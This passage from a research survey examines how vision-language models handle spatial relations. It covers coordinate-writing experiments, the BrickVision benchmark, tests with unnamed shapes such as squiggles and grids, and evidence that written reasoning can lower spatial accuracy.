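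To find the source of the errors, Maheshwari and colleagues took 163 cases that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking got wrong and replaced some image patches with noise. They then restored the original vectors, one point in the network at a time, and measured how much of the probability lost to the noise returned. Recovery was close to 100 percent throughout the encoder, 15 to 30 percent at the mergers, and 100 percent again at the first layer of the backbone. They conclude that spatial information becomes inaccessible at the mergers.

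This conclusion doesn't follow, because the original vectors at the first backbone layer came from a run in which the image information had passed through the mergers. If the mergers had destroyed what the model needed for its prediction, restoring that layer could not have brought the prediction back. The dip more likely reflects the model's design. Besides its main merger, Qwen3-VL has one on each of its three side routes from the encoder to the backbone's early layers. When the experimenters restored one merger, the other three still carried the effects of the noise. *Dual Mechanisms* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B, where exchanging strips in the main merger's output had no effect but exchanging them after the backbone's first layers did.

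The parallel routes may not be the full explanation, because restoring a late block of the encoder also leaves the earliest side routes disturbed, yet recovery there was nearly complete. Restoring all four mergers at once would test this explanation better. It would still not show what merging discards in ordinary use, because the experiment uses cases where the model answered wrongly and tracks the word it originally preferred. Full recovery means that the model returned to its original prediction, which does not show whether the correct depth order was available. Probing for depth order before and after the mergers would test this directly.

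At least left-right information survives the merging, since Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 98.6 percent of the COCO questions in *Dual Mechanisms* with the options in both orders. Its difficulty with hidden objects may come from the encoder, the mergers or the backbone, but the present evidence does not establish which.

### The reach of experiments on small models

Most of the open models in these experiments were small. The largest that Kang and colleagues steered had 14 billion parameters, and Cui and colleagues tested none above 8 billion. Even models of similar size can solve the same task differently, as Pixtral did in *Dual Mechanisms*. The strongest commercial models may also solve it differently.

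The questions were also simple, mostly involving two or three objects and a choice between left and right or above and below. Much of the evidence comes from cases that the models answered correctly, because an experimenter needs a clear difference between two runs to see what a swap changes. Findings about how a model succeeds on three squares may not explain why it fails on images of crowded rooms.

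Changing a representation and removing it test different things. If mirroring the position code alone produces the mirrored answer, the code is sufficient to change the answer. Removing information tests whether the model needs it, but finding no effect is hard to interpret when several parts of the network hold the same information. For example, Qwen2.5-VL judged relations well without the target's tokens, but it may still use those tokens when they are present.

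According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, whether these vectors represent positions also depends on why training preserved them. The experiments have found vectors that carry an object's position and shown that changing them changes the answer. But none has tracked spatial IDs through ordinary training to test whether they persist because they help the model answer correctly. The small Qwen2 model did better when it formed accurate IDs, but the researchers had rewarded the IDs directly.

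## Tests of pointing and of objects that have no name

Some models write image coordinates while they reason. When asked where a knife is relative to a cake, such a model might write that the cake is at [516, 472] and the knife is at [81, 480], and conclude that the knife is on the left. The two numbers give the horizontal and vertical position on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Developers hope that this keeps the reasoning tied to the image and lets people check each step. But a model such as GLaMM can mark objects accurately and still do badly on questions about their relations, so even a correct coordinate may not contribute to the answer.

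### Randomizing coordinates as the model writes them

A model can write coordinates without using the image. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) gave a plain gray image to ViGoRL, a model trained to write coordinates, and asked where the cave was relative to the trees. ViGoRL gave coordinates for the cave entrance and answered that it was below the trees. Coordinates can also come too late to affect the answer. *GRIT* (2025) reports that its models, which were trained to write boxes as they reason, sometimes gave the answer first and reasoned afterwards.

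In *Where and Why Is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether coordinates affect the answer by replacing them with random ones. The timing of the replacement matters because a model may use the correct coordinates to work out that the knife is to the left of the cake, and write that down. If an experimenter scrambles the coordinates only after the model has finished reasoning, the model can still answer from that sentence. The coordinates would then seem useless even if the model had relied on them.

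Yan and colleagues therefore replaced each coordinate with a random one as soon as the model had written it. They also discarded the model's stored computations for the original numbers, so everything it wrote next depended on the random ones. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 20 sampled answers per question.

| Model | MultihopSpatial | SpatialMQA | V* | CountQA |
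|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR-7B-CI | −0.62 | −0.50 | +0.55 | −0.18 |
| TreeVGR-7B-RL | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −3.19 |
| iVGR-8B | −0.93 | −0.41 | −0.99 | −2.64 |
| DeepEyes-7B | +0.63 | +0.02 | −0.68 | −0.50 |
| Yan and colleagues' model, coordinates added in passing | −1.64 | −0.61 | −2.36 | −0.23 |
| Yan and colleagues' model, "Looking at [516, 472], I see ..." | −3.63 | −2.50 | −4.16 | −3.88 |

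Making every coordinate wrong changed the four open models' accuracy by less than one point on the two spatial tests and on V*, a test of fine visual detail. Only counting accuracy fell noticeably, and only in two of the models. *iVGR* (2026) had found that models trained to write coordinates often did better when they reasoned in words alone, and attributed this to errors in the coordinates. That explanation is hard to maintain if wrong coordinates do so little harm.

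However, the image remains available throughout, so a model can ignore a wrong coordinate and use the image again. The test shows that these models don't need the coordinates they write, but they may still have good information about position. Learning to write coordinates might also improve a model's reasoning in words, as *iVGR* argues, but any such improvement isn't general. When Kancheti and colleagues ran TreeVGR on 13 spatial benchmarks, it scored higher than its base model on V* but slightly lower on average (61.1 versus 62.7 percent).

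### The same training with and without coordinates

Yan and colleagues measured what coordinates add by training two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on worked answers to spatial questions, one with coordinates and one without. Gemini 3.5 Flash explained each answer in words, then edited the explanation to include correct coordinates, so the two sets of explanations differed in little else. Each version then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The table shows 7 of the 11 tests.

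| Test | Words only | With coordinates | Difference | Difference after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialMQA | 53.7% | 52.7% | −1.0 ± 2.1 | −0.9 ± 1.8 |
| MultihopSpatial | 55.1% | 53.9% | −1.3 ± 1.3 | −2.7 ± 1.9 |
| EmbSpatial | 73.0% | 73.3% | +0.2 ± 0.7 | −1.7 ± 0.9 |
| VSR | 80.3% | 80.1% | −0.2 ± 1.5 | −5.5 ± 1.3 |
| V* | 83.4% | 84.4% | +1.0 ± 2.7 | +2.3 ± 2.7 |
| CountQA | 29.1% | 32.7% | +3.6 ± 2.4 | +3.4 ± 3.3 |
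| FSC-147 | 7.7% | 10.3% | +2.6 ± 1.3 | +2.1 ± 1.4 |

Coordinates helped on both counting tests, CountQA and FSC-147, but brought no significant gain on any test of spatial relations or fine detail. The counting gains were small, and the better model still got nine out of ten FSC-147 questions wrong. The gains did appear at both stages, even though the worked answers came from sets of spatial questions.

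After reinforcement learning, the version with coordinates did significantly worse on three spatial tests. The coordinates themselves may not be the cause, because training also rewarded that version for accurate coordinates, a goal the other version did not have.

A model can also depend on its coordinates without becoming more accurate. The phrase "Looking at [516, 472], I see" made the model more sensitive to randomized coordinates but improved only the counting scores. Yan and colleagues also trained models on partly or wholly random coordinates. The models trained on wholly random coordinates learned not to use them, and randomizing the coordinates at test time lowered their MultihopSpatial score by only 0.15 points instead of 3.63. Their accuracy on the spatial tests stayed about the same, while their accuracy on CountQA fell.

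### Things that words cannot single out

Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to whether words can identify the objects. In a question about a knife and a cake, the words "knife" and "cake" are enough to keep track of both. Someone counting forty similar gray shapes has to remember which ones they have counted, but no short description distinguishes one shape from another. The researchers call references to such shapes "undescribable references" and propose that coordinates help mainly when a task requires such references.

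The researchers tested this with three artificial tasks. In wire tracing, eight tangled wires connect terminals on the left to terminals on the right, and the model has to find where one wire ends. In the counting task, the model counts the copies of an outlined polygon among 29 to 41 polygons. In arrow following, each of 48 blobs has an arrow pointing to another, and the model follows the arrows for up to six steps. For each task, they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer directly, to reason in words or to reason with coordinates.

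On wire tracing, the model reached 69.3 percent with coordinates and 24.4 percent with words, where guessing would give 12.5 percent. On the counting task, it reached 95.2 percent with coordinates and 34.4 percent when it answered directly. The 34.4 percent is close to guessing, because the number of copies took only four values. When the researchers added text labels to the pictures and let the verbal reasoning refer to them, words did better than coordinates on all three tasks.

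The training examples for arrow following suggest why. The same blob is "[311, 632]" in one version, "the blob at the middle left of the image (the sixth from the left)" in the verbal version, and "blob 37" in the labeled version. To use the verbal description, the model has to count blobs from the left, which is itself hard. A better verbal system, such as named rows and columns, might do nearly as well as coordinates, but that would amount to a coordinate system. The experiment therefore supports a slightly different conclusion, that a model reasoning in text needs a short, unique name for each thing it has to return to, such as a coordinate, which it can generate itself.

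Such a coordinate is also a good candidate for a grounded symbol. The model writes it because something is at that place and later uses it to find the same place again. Randomizing the coordinates during these tasks would test this directly, since a model that relies on them should then fail to find the right place.

### BrickVision

Yan and colleagues argue that most existing benchmarks can't show this benefit because words are enough to identify their objects. So they built BrickVision, a set of 1,000 questions about pictures of toy-brick piles that look alike except for small differences in shape. The model has to point to the two identical piles ("duplicate"), point to the only pile without a copy ("unpaired"), find a piece shown in an enlarged inset ("crop"), or count the bricks that meet a condition, such as having a small brick on top.

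| Model | Crop | Counting | Duplicate | Unpaired | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0% | 25.2% | 74.8% | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.2% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.4% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to answer directly | 8.1% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to reason in words | 85.2% | 66.4% | 39.1% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
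| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to reason with coordinates | 91.6% | 95.3% | 64.7% | 79.9% | 82.9% |

GPT-6 Astra scored far above the other models that had no special training for the test. Yan and colleagues do not know why and leave the question to later work. Astra's lead comes almost entirely from the three pointing tasks. In counting, the correct answers ranged from 2 to 7, so guessing among them would be right about 17 percent of the time. Astra was only moderately better than that, and the other commercial models were no better.

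Coordinates raised the trained models' overall score from 61.2 to 82.9 percent, which supports the claim that they help. But BrickVision doesn't strictly require coordinates in the reasoning. A small model trained to reason in words beat every commercial model except Astra, and on the crop task it came within seven points of the version with coordinates.

A model may score low on BrickVision because it doesn't see that one brick is turned the other way, loses track of which piles it has compared, or points badly. Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 8.5 percent, often pointed at empty parts of the picture. Labeling the piles, as Yan and colleagues did with the wires, would help separate these causes. If Claude Opus 5.5 did much better with labels, its main problem would be keeping track of the piles. If it did no better, it probably could not see or compare the details.

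### Missing names or poor resolution

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 visual puzzles of 22 types, such as mazes, tangled lines, shadows to match and blocks to count. Adults solved 94.1 percent of them. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, solved 49.7 percent, and the next best, GPT-5.2, solved 34.4 percent. On a subset of 20 puzzles, most models did worse than three-year-olds, and Gemini scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. The children all came from one school population, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

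Chen and colleagues believe that models fail because they turn shapes into words and lose detail. Other results in their paper fit this account less well. Versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason in writing did slightly better than versions without that training (22.2 and 19.5 percent for the largest model), although by this account writing should lose more detail. Image generators, which can draw the solution instead of describing it, solved none of the mazes. They are different models, so this is only weak evidence that words are not the only obstacle. Yan and colleagues add that many of the puzzles have lettered options, which give names to objects that were meant to have none.

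Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, used much simpler pictures. Each of 15 grids had 15 rows and 15 columns, with between 11 and 42 percent of the cells filled. One picture of each grid showed the filled cells as "#" and the empty ones as ".", while another showed black and white squares. Three models had to copy the grids without using code. Besides the share of correct cells, Levental reports an F1 score for the filled cells. With P as the share of the cells a model marked as filled that really were filled, and R as the share of the filled cells that it found,

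$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Model | Symbols: correct cells | Symbols: F1 | Squares: correct cells | Squares: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6% | 83.4% | 66.9% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.3% | 84.0% | 65.9% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 83.9% | 62.8% | 73.3% | 28.7% |

The results for squares are worse than they look. An average grid had about 60 filled cells out of 225, so a model that left every cell empty would get about 73 percent right. None of the three models did better than that. Gemini filled in dense grids with a repeated L-shape unrelated to the picture.

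Levental suggests that the models behave as if they had a precise pathway for reading text and a much less precise one for everything else. He argues that low resolution can't be the cause, because both kinds of picture go through the same processing. The same blur can still damage one kind of picture more than another, but it should damage thin characters at least as much as solid squares, so resolution alone is an unlikely explanation.

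The two kinds of picture also differ in spacing. Characters have gaps between them, while neighboring black squares merge into one shape whose length the model has to judge. Merging is probably not the main problem, at least for Claude, because adding gridlines barely helped it (an F1 of 32.6 percent). The models have also been trained much more on copying lines of text than on copying patterns of squares. Levental ran each condition only once, through the companies' websites, but the difference in scores is far too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

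A fair control would keep the shapes and their size the same and change only whether the model has names for them. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, did this with random closed curves called squiggles. The model sees a marked squiggle in one picture and must find its match among four in another. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 29.0 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. With familiar shapes such as stars, it was right 54.1 percent of the time. The researchers then taught it a name for each squiggle through tasks that never involved comparing two pictures. Accuracy rose to 86.0 percent with the names of ordinary objects, 70.2 percent with human names and 62.8 percent with random strings such as "0QK2Z2".

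Names therefore help even when they are arbitrary, but learning them also gave the model practice in telling squiggles apart, which could account for part of the gain. Names were also unnecessary. When Shahgir and colleagues trained the model directly to match squiggles, it reached about 99 percent on squiggles it had never seen and did as well on simple mazes, for which it had no names either. The pictures must have contained enough detail, so poor resolution can't be the main cause of the model's failures on these shapes.

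In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) disputes that missing names explain the failure. Shahgir and colleagues had compared the model's internal vectors at the marked places and shown that they contained the right match. Zhang objects that the matching squiggles are exact copies, so this comparison measures little more than identical pixels. It also uses places that are already marked, while the model has to find them for itself. A fairer probe reads only the position from which the model gives its answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this probe identified the right squiggle 64 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 41 percent of the time. Names raised both numbers, but the gap for familiar shapes was almost the same size.

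Zhang concludes that models fail in two ways. With squiggles, they compare the pictures, and the result reaches the position from which they answer, but they don't use it in the answer. When they have to match parts of objects across photographs, the visual tokens contain the match, but the models compare them only weakly and the result never reaches that position. The comparison depends on a small set of attention heads that carry information from the first picture's tokens to the second's. Blocking this transfer in 32 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy on squiggles by 15 points. Training only such heads raised accuracy on the photographs by 25 to 28 points.

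Models, then, seem to fail on squiggles mainly because they don't use the result of their comparison, rather than because they see too poorly. Names raise accuracy without removing this problem. Nobody has run an equivalent control for Levental's squares or for *BabyVision*. For the squares, researchers could replace "#" and "." with two unfamiliar marks of the same size and spacing, and test the model before and after teaching it their names. Levental proposes printing a letter inside each square, which would also help. For the *BabyVision* puzzles, researchers could enlarge the pictures in one version and label their parts in another, since enlarging should help a model with poor resolution and labels should help one that lacks names.

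### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Names and labels help a model that reasons in words, but reasoning in words can also lower accuracy. Kancheti and colleagues tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that asking for written reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3 percent on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.7 to 59.7 percent. They also tested eight models built from it and trained to reason in writing, and seven scored below the original model's direct answers, two of them by less than 0.2 points. Asking for written reasoning had a small and inconsistent effect on five GPT models, from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.5.

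Kancheti and colleagues attribute the visual details that models invent to the text. When given a blank image and the option "cannot determine", Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76 percent of the time when answering directly and 43 percent after reasoning in writing.

Chenhao Zhang's *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) examines how the harm arises. Irrelevant text of the same length had little effect on accuracy when it came in a separate turn, and showing the image again after the reasoning hardly helped, so the content of the writing must matter. Zhang had seven open models reason about photographs, removed their concluding sentences, and then mirrored the photographs while keeping the rest of the text. A model that had written "left" almost always answered "left", even though the mirrored photograph now showed the opposite. On a scale from 0 (the answer ignores the image) to 100 (the answer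 always follows it), the models averaged 69.6 when they answered directly and 3.4 with their own text in place.

This may also explain why random coordinates reduce performance so little on spatial questions. A model could write "the knife is left of the cake" from the image, regardless of the coordinates before it, and then answer from the word "left". The two studies used different models, so testing this would require changing the coordinates and the word separately in the same model.

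If the answer follows the text, writing should help whenever the written relation is more accurate than the direct answer, and Zhang found such cases. On a test with overlapping shapes, InternVL3.5-38B usually answered that the lower shape was closer to the viewer. Writing weakened this bias, and accuracy rose by 11.6 points. Qwen3-VL-32B already read the overlaps well, and writing lowered its accuracy by 6 points. In about a quarter of the cases where writing turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had written a true relation and then drawn the wrong conclusion, for instance by writing that F is in front of K and then denying that K is behind F.

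Written reasoning did not significantly hurt the strongest commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. When Zhang changed the image but kept the models' earlier text, these models followed the new image, scoring 74 to 92 on the harder pictures. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 scored between 1 and 4 and kept to their text, as the open models had. But Zhang ran these three with their hidden reasoning switched off, while Claude and GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned again before answering. The difference may come from this extra reasoning, which lets a model check what it wrote against the picture.
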